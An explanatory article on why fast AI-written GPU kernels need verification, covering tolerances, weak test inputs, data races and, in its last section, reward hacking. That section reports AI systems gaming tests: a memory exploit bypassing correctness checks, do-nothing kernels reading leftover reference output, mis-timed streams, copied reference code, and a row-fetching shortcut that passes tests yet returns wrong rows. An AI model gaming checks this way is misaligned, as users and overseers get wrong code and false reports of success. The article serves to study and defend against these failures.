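# Why fast AI-written code still needs verification and security auditing before deployment

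## What do correct, fast and secure mean for a piece of code?

AI models now write a large share of new software, including low-level programs meant to make a chip finish its work sooner. Developers usually accept such a program once it runs faster than a trusted version and gives matching answers on a few tests. These checks don't establish how the program behaves on other inputs or what a hostile user could do with it. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run on thousands of threads of a graphics processor at once.

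Code is functionally correct if it gives the output its specification requires for every input it has to handle. The specification can be a formula or a written statement, but in machine learning it is more often a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program whose outputs define the right answer. That program is generally a few lines of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. Performance is the time, memory or energy that code uses to produce its output. Code is secure to the extent that it lacks vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can use to make software do what it should not.

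Code can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that adds two lists of numbers one pair at a time on a single thread is correct but slow. If it ignores its inputs and returns a list of zeros, it is very fast but wrong, though an attacker gains nothing from it. If it adds quickly and accurately but doesn't check the list length the caller gives, it works for honest callers, but a dishonest caller can make it read memory that belongs to someone else.

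### How a GPU kernel works

In low-level code, the programmer decides details that ordinary languages hide, such as which thread handles which number, where the data sits and how many bits each value gets. Programmers take this trouble because every AI model runs the same few operations over and over. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab argues in its *KernelBench* announcement that at the scale of ChatGPT even a 5% speedup saves significant energy and money. Expert labour limits how quickly such code gets written. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) notes that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of modern language models, appeared in 2022, five years after the model design it serves. Adapting it to NVIDIA's next generation of chips took two years from those chips' release.

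CUDA, the chipmaker NVIDIA's programming platform, groups threads into blocks and blocks into a grid. Every thread runs the same code. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains that a thread calculates which piece of data to process from its position in its block, the block's number and the block size. To add two lists, thread *i* reads the *i*-th entry of each, adds them and writes the sum to the *i*-th place of the output.

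Threads come in whole blocks, so there are often more threads than numbers. With 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256 threads, four blocks start 1,024 threads, and the last 24 have no number to process. The kernel therefore begins with a bounds check, which lets a thread continue only if its index is smaller than the length of the list. Without this check, the extra threads would read and write past the end of the arrays. In NVIDIA's guide, the C++ version of the example includes the check, but the Python version printed next to it does not, so the Python version is correct only when the number of threads equals the number of entries.

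Much of the speed comes from how the code uses memory. All threads can use the large but comparatively slow global memory, and each block also has a small, fast scratchpad called shared memory. The pattern in which threads read global memory also affects speed, because the chip fetches it in pieces of 32 bytes. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* gives the example of 32 threads that each need 4 bytes. If neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, the chip moves 128 bytes and uses all of them. If the numbers lie 32 bytes or more apart, the code gives the same answer, but the chip moves 1,024 bytes and uses only 12.5% of them.

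Shared memory makes another kind of error possible. In one of NVIDIA's examples, each of 128 threads copies one number into shared memory, and then a single thread adds them all up. A barrier between the two steps is an instruction that makes every thread in the block wait until all of them have reached it. Without the barrier, the adding thread may start before the others have finished writing. This is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory without an agreed order and at least one of them writes to it. The result can then depend on timing, so the kernel might give the right sum on one run and a wrong one on the next.

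### Number formats and rounding

Computers store fractions approximately. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set how large or small it can be, and mantissa bits that set its precision. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) gives the bit layouts of the three formats that matter most here, and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the rounding errors of the two shorter formats.

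| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000006 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.0005 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.004 |

The 16-bit formats halve the data a kernel has to move compared with 32-bit formats, but each has a different drawback. In fp16, 300 × 300 is too large and becomes infinity. The product fits in bf16, but rounding errors are about eight times as large as in fp16.

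Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. Just above 256, bf16 can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2, or 258. NVIDIA's white paper on floating-point arithmetic shows the same effect in fp32, where both results follow the international standard but differ in their last digits. A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions, so its result shouldn't be required to match the reference exactly. Whoever compares the two has to choose a tolerance, the largest numerical difference from the reference that still counts as correct.

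These differences can cause problems. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compares two standard ways of computing attention, the operation that FlashAttention speeds up. In fp32, they agreed to within 0.0001 on every score the language model gave to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In bf16, switching between them changed the model's top choice on 8.0% of prompts. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces a related problem to the same cause. The software that trains a model and the software that runs it use different kernels, and their bf16 rounding errors diverge.

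### Measuring speed

Speedup is the running time of the baseline divided by the running time of the new code. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the new code takes 1, the speedup is 2x. Anything below 1x is a slowdown. Because single timings vary, Ouyang and colleagues run each program three times to warm up the chip, then time it 100 times and take the mean. The spread between their timings stayed below 3% of that mean.

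Benchmark reports on kernels often average speedups with the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product of *n* speedups. The ordinary average can give contradictory results. Suppose a new kernel is twice as fast as the old one on one task and half as fast on another. Its speedups of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, a gain of 25%. But the old kernel's speedups over the new one are 0.5 and 2, so it also appears 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1x in both directions, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends it for this reason. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a geometric mean of 0.88x for its best model, which means that the model's kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

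A well-known drawback of the geometric mean is that it does not track total running time. If one task speeds up from 100 to 50 milliseconds and another slows down from 1 to 2, the total falls from 101 to 52 milliseconds, but the geometric mean of the speedups is still 1x. Someone who knows which tasks they will run, and how often, is better off adding up the times.

A speedup also depends as much on the baseline as on the new code. PyTorch can run a model step by step or compile it first. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on single operations, kernels from the model DeepSeek R1 beat the step-by-step mode on 12% of tasks and the compiled mode on 38%. The compiled mode was easier to beat because compiling adds overhead that is significant for small jobs. The chip matters too. On short sequences of operations, the same model's kernels beat step-by-step PyTorch on 36% of tasks on one NVIDIA card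 and 47% on another.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at NVIDIA, proposes a steadier measure of speed, which compares a kernel's running time with the least time the hardware could need. A kernel cannot finish until the chip has done all the arithmetic and moved all the data, so the minimum is the larger of those two times. Speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with the distance from that minimum. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware required.

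### What an optimiser may give up for speed

A better algorithm can make code faster without making it less correct. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and performs a full multiplication. Several AI models generated code that instead multiplies each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which gives the same result. Ouyang and colleagues measured that kernel at 13 times the speed of PyTorch, and it is just as correct for ordinary numbers.

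Fusion also often speeds up code with little sacrifice. Four lines of PyTorch that multiply, divide, sum and scale normally write their intermediate results to slow memory and read them back. One generated kernel did all four steps in a single pass and ran 2.6 times as fast. But it replaced four easy-to-read lines with about thirty lines of CUDA, so a reviewer has to work harder to see that the two versions do the same thing.

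Other savings are legitimate if the people who will use the code know about them and can accept them. A kernel can use more memory to save time. It can work for only one input size, which suits a model whose sizes never change. It can also give up precision. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the company's compiler has a fast mode that turns extremely small numbers into zero and does not round the results of division and square roots to the nearest possible value.

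Researchers disagree about how much a kernel may reduce numerical precision to gain speed. The Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately chose a generous tolerance so that models could change number formats and try other algorithms. *CuTeGen* (2026) describes an AI system for writing kernels whose developers inspected every kernel by hand and rejected any speedup that came from computing in lower precision than the reference. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to compute in fewer bits if its inputs and outputs keep their types and the results meet tight tolerances. This compromise seems the most sensible, since users need a sufficiently accurate answer, however many bits are used to compute it. It only works if somebody has decided beforehand how accurate the answer must be for the job.

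Some speedups are wrong because they remove a protection that the specification assumes, such as a bounds check, a barrier or an error signal. Leaving out bounds checks and barriers saves a little time, and the kernel can still appear to work on inputs that happen to fit. According to NVIDIA's white paper, GPUs have no status flag to record that a calculation has overflowed, so often the only sign of a problem is a non-finite value in the output, meaning an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero times infinity). Code that silently replaces these values with zeros removes that sign.

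It is not always obvious whether a kernel is correct, as the diagonal-matrix kernel shows. If the other matrix contains an infinity, the PyTorch reference multiplies it by the off-diagonal zeros and fills the rest of that column with NaN. The fast kernel skips those zeros, so the other rows are unaffected. It is right by the mathematics of diagonal scaling, but wrong if the reference program is the specification. Most people would prefer the fast kernel's answer, but a system that relies on NaN to detect the infinity would miss it.

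### How a generated kernel gets accepted

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released with a colleague from Princeton, set the pattern that most later work follows. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. For each task an AI model receives a PyTorch reference and has to write a replacement that does the same job faster, in any programming language and by any technique. A harness, meaning the program that runs the tests, then takes over:

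1. It compiles the new code.
2. It generates five sets of random inputs in fixed shapes, runs both programs and compares the outputs. The tolerance is 0.01, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the value.
3. It times both programs and computes the speedup.

Code that compiles may still be incorrect. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a newer benchmark, 64.2% of the kernels from a system called KernelAgent compiled, but only 10.8% were correct.

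Ouyang and colleagues sum up the outcome in a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than a threshold *p*:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > *p*) / (number of all tasks)

fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast_1 is the share that are correct and run faster than the baseline. A wrong kernel doesn't count however fast it is, and a correct one doesn't count if it misses the speed threshold. Neither metric measures security.

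The researchers used only five inputs because checking more takes longer. To see whether more would help, they ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some runs and failed others, which is decent evidence that five inputs catch errors as well as a hundred of the same kind. The test didn't cover other kinds of input, such as different shapes or extreme values, where kernels can fail after passing everything else.

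In the first results, the best models produced a correct kernel faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, a later system of cooperating AI agents, produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks by the benchmark's standard. Part of the progress came from giving models the harness's output and letting them try again. With error messages and timing data over ten rounds, DeepSeek R1 went from 36% to 72% on the sequences of operations. This arrangement is now common in engineering practice. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Baidu in which coding agents propose kernels and a harness enforces compilation, correctness and timing. An agent that works this way is optimising against the test, so what it learns to produce depends on the test's quality. The Stanford group revised its tasks and tests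 in the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* after seeing entries that passed without doing the intended work.

### Testing, formal verification and security audit

Testing shows whether the code gave acceptable outputs on the inputs somebody tried. Tests take little effort and run on the real chip, and a failure is usually solid proof of a bug. Ouyang and colleagues argue that random tests suit AI kernels particularly well because they have few branches and mostly do arithmetic, so a mistake tends to show up on almost any input. This is plausible for a wrong formula, but less so for a missing bounds check, which does no harm when the list length is an exact multiple of the block size.

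Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers. For the list-adding kernel, one could prove that for every length each output entry is the sum of the two input entries, and that no thread touches memory outside the arrays. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, a consequence of Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. This does not rule out a proof about one particular kernel, and they name formal verification as a direction for future work. Every proof also has a trust boundary, the assumptions it relies on but does not check. Here, one assumption would be that both arrays are as long as the caller says.

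A security auditor starts with the attacker, asking who controls each input, what that person might want, and whether any defect would let them get it. For example, KernelBench's prompt shows every model a sample solution, an AI-written kernel that adds two lists. The kernel has a bounds check, but it uses the length of the first list and never checks the length of the second. Both lists always have 128 entries in the benchmark, so the kernel passes and is correct for that specification. If a service used this kernel and let a stranger choose the second list, a short list would make the threads read past its end into adjacent GPU memory, which might hold another user's data. PyTorch's own addition would have rejected most such mismatched lists with an error.

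## How can code pass its tests and still be wrong?

A test needs a rule for deciding whether an output is correct, which software testers call a test oracle. The usual oracle for GPU kernels compares the new kernel's output with the reference's number by number. If *x* is a number from the kernel and *y* is the matching number from the reference, the kernel passes when every pair satisfies

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*y*|

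The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance, and the relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance that grows with the size of the correct answer. PyTorch's function for this comparison is called allclose, and many papers use that name for the whole check. The first version of KernelBench set both tolerances to 0.01, so a kernel's output could be off by 1.01 when the correct answer was 100, by 0.02 when it was 1, and by 0.01 when it was 0.

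Ouyang and colleagues test each kernel on five random inputs. These inputs all come from one distribution and have the same shape and number format, so a kernel can have errors that none of them could reveal.

### A kernel that returns only zeros

The absolute tolerance can let wrong answers pass when the correct answers are very small. Softmax, an operation in nearly every language model, turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each number, then divides each result by the total. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The largest share, for an entry close to 1, is roughly 2.718 / (393,216 × 1.718), or 0.000004, because *e* is about 2.718 and the average of *e*ˣ over this range is about 1.718.

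A kernel that does no work and returns zeros would pass the current version of the benchmark. Its largest error would be 0.000004. The benchmark allows an error of 0.0001 in fp32, which is 25 times larger, and 0.01 in the 16-bit formats, which is about 2,500 times larger.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, report that a kernel returning only zeros passes four of the 60 single-operation tasks they examined at the 16-bit tolerance, and two of them even at a tolerance of 0.0001. Two softmax kernels in their own bf16 results also passed because the tolerance was too loose, although neither returned only zeros. One wrote just 0.3% of its output and was recorded as a 283x speedup. They investigated it because no kernel could move that much data so fast. The other applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers,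 so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1 and its entries were hundreds of times too large. It still passed because an entry of 0.001 is within 0.01 of the right answer, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Checking the sum of a single row would have exposed the error in either kernel.

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) confirms the softmax result and shows that the check misses larger relative errors as rows get longer. At a tolerance of 0.01, an error of 39% of the output can pass in a row of 64 numbers, and an error about 2,500 times the size of the output can pass in a row of 393,216. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged many tasks in its revision of KernelBench to get steadier timings, which weakens the numerical check for operations like softmax.

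People had noticed the general problem earlier. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reran the benchmark for its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) and dropped every task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The Stanford lab preferred to repair tasks where it could, but the softmax task still accepted zeros in September 2026.

In some tasks the answer barely depends on the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples from KernelBench. One is the mean of a softmax row, which is always 1 divided by the row's length, so a kernel can return that constant without reading the input values. The other is relu(*x* − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is zero for any *x* between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero passes if the tests use only those values, even though it is wrong for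 *x* = 3.

### One distribution, one shape, one number format

Many KernelBench inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues point out that such inputs wouldn't reveal that a ReLU had been deleted from a kernel, because there are no negative numbers for it to replace. Softmax code normally subtracts the largest number in the row before computing any powers, since *e*¹⁰⁰ is too large for fp32. A kernel without this safeguard also passes, because *e*ˣ cannot overflow when *x* is below 1. Testing more inputs from the same range wouldn't expose either error.

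In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 published AI-written CUDA kernels. Five random inputs exposed failures in 177 of them, and 32 random inputs exposed failures in only 179. Varying the distribution of the values while keeping the number of tests at 32 raised the count to 289, and it reached 309 with boundary values such as zeros and extreme magnitudes. Some of the additional failures come from inputs that a kernel's publisher may never have meant it to handle, but the comparison still suggests that the variety of inputs matters far more than their number.

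*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that an AI system wrote to add up 64 numbers and apply GELU, a function that is almost zero for strongly negative inputs. The kernel's loop stops one step early, so it adds up only half of the numbers. With the benchmark's usual inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both well below zero, so GELU turns both into almost zero. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance. Inputs with larger positive values would make the error obvious.

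Testing in only one number format leaves a similar gap. Li and colleagues describe a matrix-multiplication kernel that agreed with its reference on 32 ordinary fp32 inputs. In fp16 it ran without raising an error, but about 723,000 of its 12.6 million outputs were outside the tolerance, some by as much as 1.0. Its publisher had not promised that it would work in fp16, but someone who used it in a 16-bit model would get wrong numbers and no warning.

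Tests in established libraries have also missed bugs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes one in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output when a sequence with saved state started partway through a large block of data. The project's test used 0.5 for both the absolute and relative tolerances at most block sizes, compared only one slice of the output, and left out bf16 for the mode where the bug occurred. The developers fixed the offset and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second bug in the same code remained until a later release.

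Du and colleagues measured which kinds of error the five-input check misses. They started with correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and made small rule-based edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus. They kept 7,384 edited kernels for which they found at least one valid input that exposed the fault. The benchmark's own check passed 16.9% of these.

| Kind of fault | Example of an edit | Share missed |
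|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | minus instead of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | different choice between tied maximums | 14.9% |
| Boundary | bounds check deleted | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | result stored in fp16 | 78.6% |

Wrong arithmetic shows up on almost any input, but the tests miss boundary faults more often because the benchmark's input sizes tend to divide evenly into blocks. The figure for precision needs a qualification because most of the missed faults in that row come from storing results in fp16, a change the benchmark's designers meant to allow. Each of those kernels still fails on some other valid input, so a user would need to know about the restriction.

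### Sarkar's planted errors

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested the usual correctness check on 24 kernels, some of them stand-ins that run on an ordinary processor. Fifteen were correct, and he planted an error in each of the other nine. The errors imitate known mistakes that language models make when writing out a formula, such as leaving the factor 0.5 out of GELU, forgetting a square root, or overwriting a running total instead of adding to it. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed shape.

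He then ran every kernel under a stricter procedure:

1. A program picks a shape from a list that mixes ordinary sizes with awkward ones, for example widths of 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025.
2. It fills the inputs with random values in fp32 or fp16, using a stored seed so that anyone can repeat the test.
3. A reference program computes the answer in fp64, a 64-bit format with far smaller rounding errors, and rounds it to the format under test.
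4. The kernel fails if any output differs from this answer by more than an absolute tolerance set for that operation and format.

With 30 rounds for each kernel and format, the procedure caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all fifteen correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention and repeated the test on five types of NVIDIA GPU, from the consumer RTX 3060 to the H100. On each GPU, the procedure caught all ten faulty kernels and passed all sixteen correct ones.

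The most instructive error is in Sarkar's softmax kernel. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, works on blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers has to go into a block of at least four. The programmer chooses what fills each spare place. Softmax needs minus infinity there, because *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, which adds nothing to the total. Sarkar's kernel uses 0 instead, so each spare place adds *e*⁰, or 1, to the total.

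For the row 1, 2, 3, the powers of *e* are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19, so the correct shares are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The faulty kernel adds an extra 1 for a spare fourth place, so it divides by 31.19 and returns 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. These add up to 0.968, and the last one is off by 0.021, more than the 0.017 that the 0.01 tolerances allow. A row of four numbers, or 256, has no spare place, and the kernel is exactly right. In Sarkar's runs, it failed none of ten tests at ordinary widths and six of ten at awkward ones. It can pass at awkward widths too, when one large entry in the row makes the extra 1 negligible.

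The perfect score is limited evidence for two reasons. Sarkar planted the errors, so the study doesn't measure how often code written by AI models is defective, as he acknowledges. And when Li and colleagues reran the extended set, even a check with five random inputs and tolerances of 0.01 caught all ten errors. Their check used Sarkar's fp64 reference, so it was not quite the ordinary one. But most of the planted errors are large. A GELU kernel without its factor of 0.5, for example, returns twice the right answer, which almost any reasonable input should reveal. The study is most convincing on errors that depend on shape, like the softmax one.

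### What better inputs and tighter tolerances add

In a companion paper, Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the extended set of 26 kernels. Every method ran each kernel eight times. Five of them show the pattern:

| Inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary widths (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
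| Mixture of ordinary and awkward widths | 71% | 0% |
| Awkward widths only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by infinities, NaNs or zeros | 94% | 73% |
| Zeros, tiny, huge and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |

Tests at ordinary widths never caught either of the two softmax masking errors in the set. Tests at awkward widths caught one of them every time and the other in 62% of runs, and needed no extra resources. But awkward widths exposed a faulty attention kernel in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for a mixture of ordinary and awkward widths, so it makes sense to test both kinds.

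The 99% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Sarkar's checking program rejects any output that contains a NaN, even when the reference returns the same NaN for the same input. Correct kernels therefore fail, and faulty kernels may fail for this reason rather than because of their faults. Sarkar recommends using awkward widths in automatic acceptance tests, and extreme values only where a person reviews the failures.

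Extreme inputs would be a problem even with better NaN handling. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰. When PyTorch computes its length in fp32, the squares overflow and the result is infinity, although the true length, about 1.4 × 10²⁰, fits in the format. A kernel that avoided the overflow would be more accurate than the reference but would fail the test. Du and colleagues reconstructed a fuzzer (a program that generates many random test inputs) from Sarkar's description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They had better results when they chose one ordinary random input for each task and usually another aimed at a particular weakness. These inputs caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the benchmark's five inputs. They also caught 94.8% of the faults that the team had not used to choose them.

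Tighter tolerances help catch errors that are too small for the usual check. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) recorded the largest error in each passing run of correct kernels. For each operation and format, it set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. This cut the tolerance for attention in fp16 from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. On seven faulty kernels, the share of test cases caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, and false alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882.

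That trade may be worse than it looks, because Sarkar measured the false alarms on the same runs he used to set the tolerances. When Shi applied the recipe to kernels from three widely used libraries, it rejected between 31% and 41% of later runs of correct kernels, because legitimate rounding error depends on the input. For one normalisation kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random data and 0.125 on rows with very little variation. A tolerance wide enough for the low-variation rows is therefore 20 times too loose for the random data.

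The reference can also be less accurate than the kernel being tested. In one of Shi's examples, the precise answer is 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, and the bf16 PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A strict comparison would reject the kernel even though it is more accurate. This is a strong argument for computing the reference in fp64, as Sarkar does.

Shi instead calculates a separate tolerance for each output from the rounding steps that a correct kernel would perform on that input. This method caught 116 of 124 planted faults and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPUs. Four common fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83 of the faults. But Shi's method requires someone to write a reference for each operation, stating where and how the kernel rounds. That seems worth the effort for an operation that thousands of people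 will run. For a quick experiment, comparing against an fp64 reference on awkward input shapes with a moderately tight tolerance gives much of the benefit.

### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose a kernel fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs independently. The probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

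*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, *n* passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent passes | Failure rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Five passes alone don't rule out that a kernel fails on four inputs out of ten. Ouyang and colleagues compared testing on five inputs with testing on a hundred and found no kernel that passed some runs and failed others, which makes such a failure rate unlikely for the usual random inputs. A tester would need about three million passes to show, with the same confidence, that a kernel fails less than once in a million inputs.

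The bound applies only to inputs from the distribution the tester sampled. For example, Biberstein and colleagues' kernel with the unfinished loop produced 400,000 simulated outputs. If these counted as independent tests, the bound would be below one failure in 130,000. That would be accurate for the benchmark's inputs, but the kernel leaves out half of the sum on every input. The calculation also assumes that the oracle recognises a wrong answer, which it doesn't for softmax and zeros, and that nobody wrote or selected the kernel to pass these particular tests.

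### Faults that depend on timing

Comparing outputs is reliable only if the same input always gives the same output, which a data race in a kernel can prevent. Suppose NVIDIA's 128-thread sum lacks its barrier, and the adding thread starts too early in one launch out of 100,000. Five tests would then all pass with a probability of 99.995%, and a thousand tests with a probability of 99%. At ten million launches a day, a service would get about a hundred wrong sums.

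Repeating the test may not help. The order in which threads run depends on the chip, the compiler and what else the chip is doing. A test harness typically runs one kernel at a time on an otherwise idle GPU, so the threads may run in nearly the same order every time. If that order is harmless, the kernel can pass any number of tests and still fail on a busy machine or a newer chip.

Du and colleagues removed single barriers from correct kernels, and 58 of the 198 faults they counted passed the five-input check. They counted only faults that had produced a wrong output at least once in their experiments, so the figures leave out any race that never showed up on their machine and probably understate the problem.

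Races also occur in AI-written code that has passed its tests. Of 600 faulty kernels that Biberstein and colleagues found in one collection of such code, 220 had synchronisation errors. In 131 of these, threads from different groups of 32 used the same shared memory without a barrier to synchronise them. Another 80 relied on the 32 threads of a group running in step, which current NVIDIA chips don't guarantee. The remaining nine had a barrier that only some of the threads reached.

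NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer reported an error or warning for all 220. The tool monitors how threads use memory while the kernel runs, so it can detect a conflict even when the output happens to be right. It covers only the runs it monitors, so ruling out races on every input requires a proof.

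## Why does optimising for speed produce code that exploits its tests?

Passing its tests is weaker evidence that a kernel is correct when the kernel was selected for passing them. AI systems that write kernels generate many candidates, measure each one and keep whichever scores best. If the measurement has a flaw, a candidate that benefits from it gets a better score than it deserves, so the system is more likely to keep it.

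Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in this way without doing the intended task. Selecting for high scores has this effect even without any plan to exploit the tests, although the term suggests one.

### How selection finds flaws

Ordinary measurement noise can make the kernel that wins a speed comparison look faster than it is. Suppose ten kernels are equally fast, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%. The lowest of the ten timings will on average be about 4.6% too low. Timing the winner again would remove most of this error.

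A flaw in the test does more damage because it favours the same kernel every time. If one of the ten kernels returns a stored answer instead of computing it, it may look a thousand times as fast as the others, and repeating the measurement gives the same false result. Even a program that made random edits would keep this kernel if it happened to produce it. Language models can produce it sooner because they are given the feedback and sometimes the test code.

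### The first cases

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, a method that repeatedly varies the best programs so far. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to marking one's own homework. Sakana AI later released *robust-kbench*, a benchmark with more varied inputs and starting values, because models could easily exploit older benchmarks.

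The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four exploits that it often saw on KernelBench:

- The code calls PyTorch or an NVIDIA library and contains no new kernel.
- The code contains a new kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads its output from memory that still holds the reference's answer.
- The kernel does its work in one queue of GPU jobs while the harness times another, so the measured time is too short.

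Code that calls PyTorch isn't new, but it still gives the right answer. A kernel that does nothing is a much worse exploit for users because, outside the test harness, its output is whatever was last in memory.

The lab recommends comparing each result with the hardware's limits. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in bf16, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter measurement must be wrong. This check can't catch an exploit whose reported time is physically possible. After the lab fixed the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. It advises people to read any code that scores highly.

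Selection can also change the model that writes the code. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to train a model to write kernels. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. In early experiments, small models often copied the PyTorch reference into their answer or wrapped it in error-handling code.

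The way the training method uses scores helps explain why this habit grew. For each task it compares 16 attempts, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If *m* attempts get the same positive score and the rest get 0, each success is worth

√((16 − *m*) / *m*)

Each success is worth 1 when eight attempts succeed, but √15, or about 3.9, when only one does, however low its original score. So when the only successful attempt was a copy of the reference, training reinforced it almost four times as strongly as it would have reinforced each of eight genuine successes.

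Switching to a stronger model helped because it could write its own working kernels. But on sequences of operations, it would rewrite an easy step such as ReLU and leave the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. The model solved 82% of the test tasks after training, up from 56% before, so the stricter rule didn't prevent it from learning.

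### Shortcuts that later tests missed

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark that asks models to speed up real codebases. Its developers gave GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the new code and a list of criteria, then used the majority of several verdicts to decide whether the new code was a reward hack. On average, this method flagged 30% of a model's attempts. The correctness tests caught many of these hacks, but those that passed made up 18% of attempts, and as many as 30% for OpenAI's o3. Hacks that met the benchmark's full standard, which also requires 95% of the expert's speedup, made up between 1% and 5%.

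One GSO task concerned code that fetches rows from a dataset. If the row numbers are consecutive, the code can take the rows as a block, which is about a hundred times as fast as gathering them one by one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a check that looked only at the first, middle and last row numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes, because 0, 2 and 4 are where they would be in an unbroken sequence. The code then returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random requests, which almost never expose the fault.

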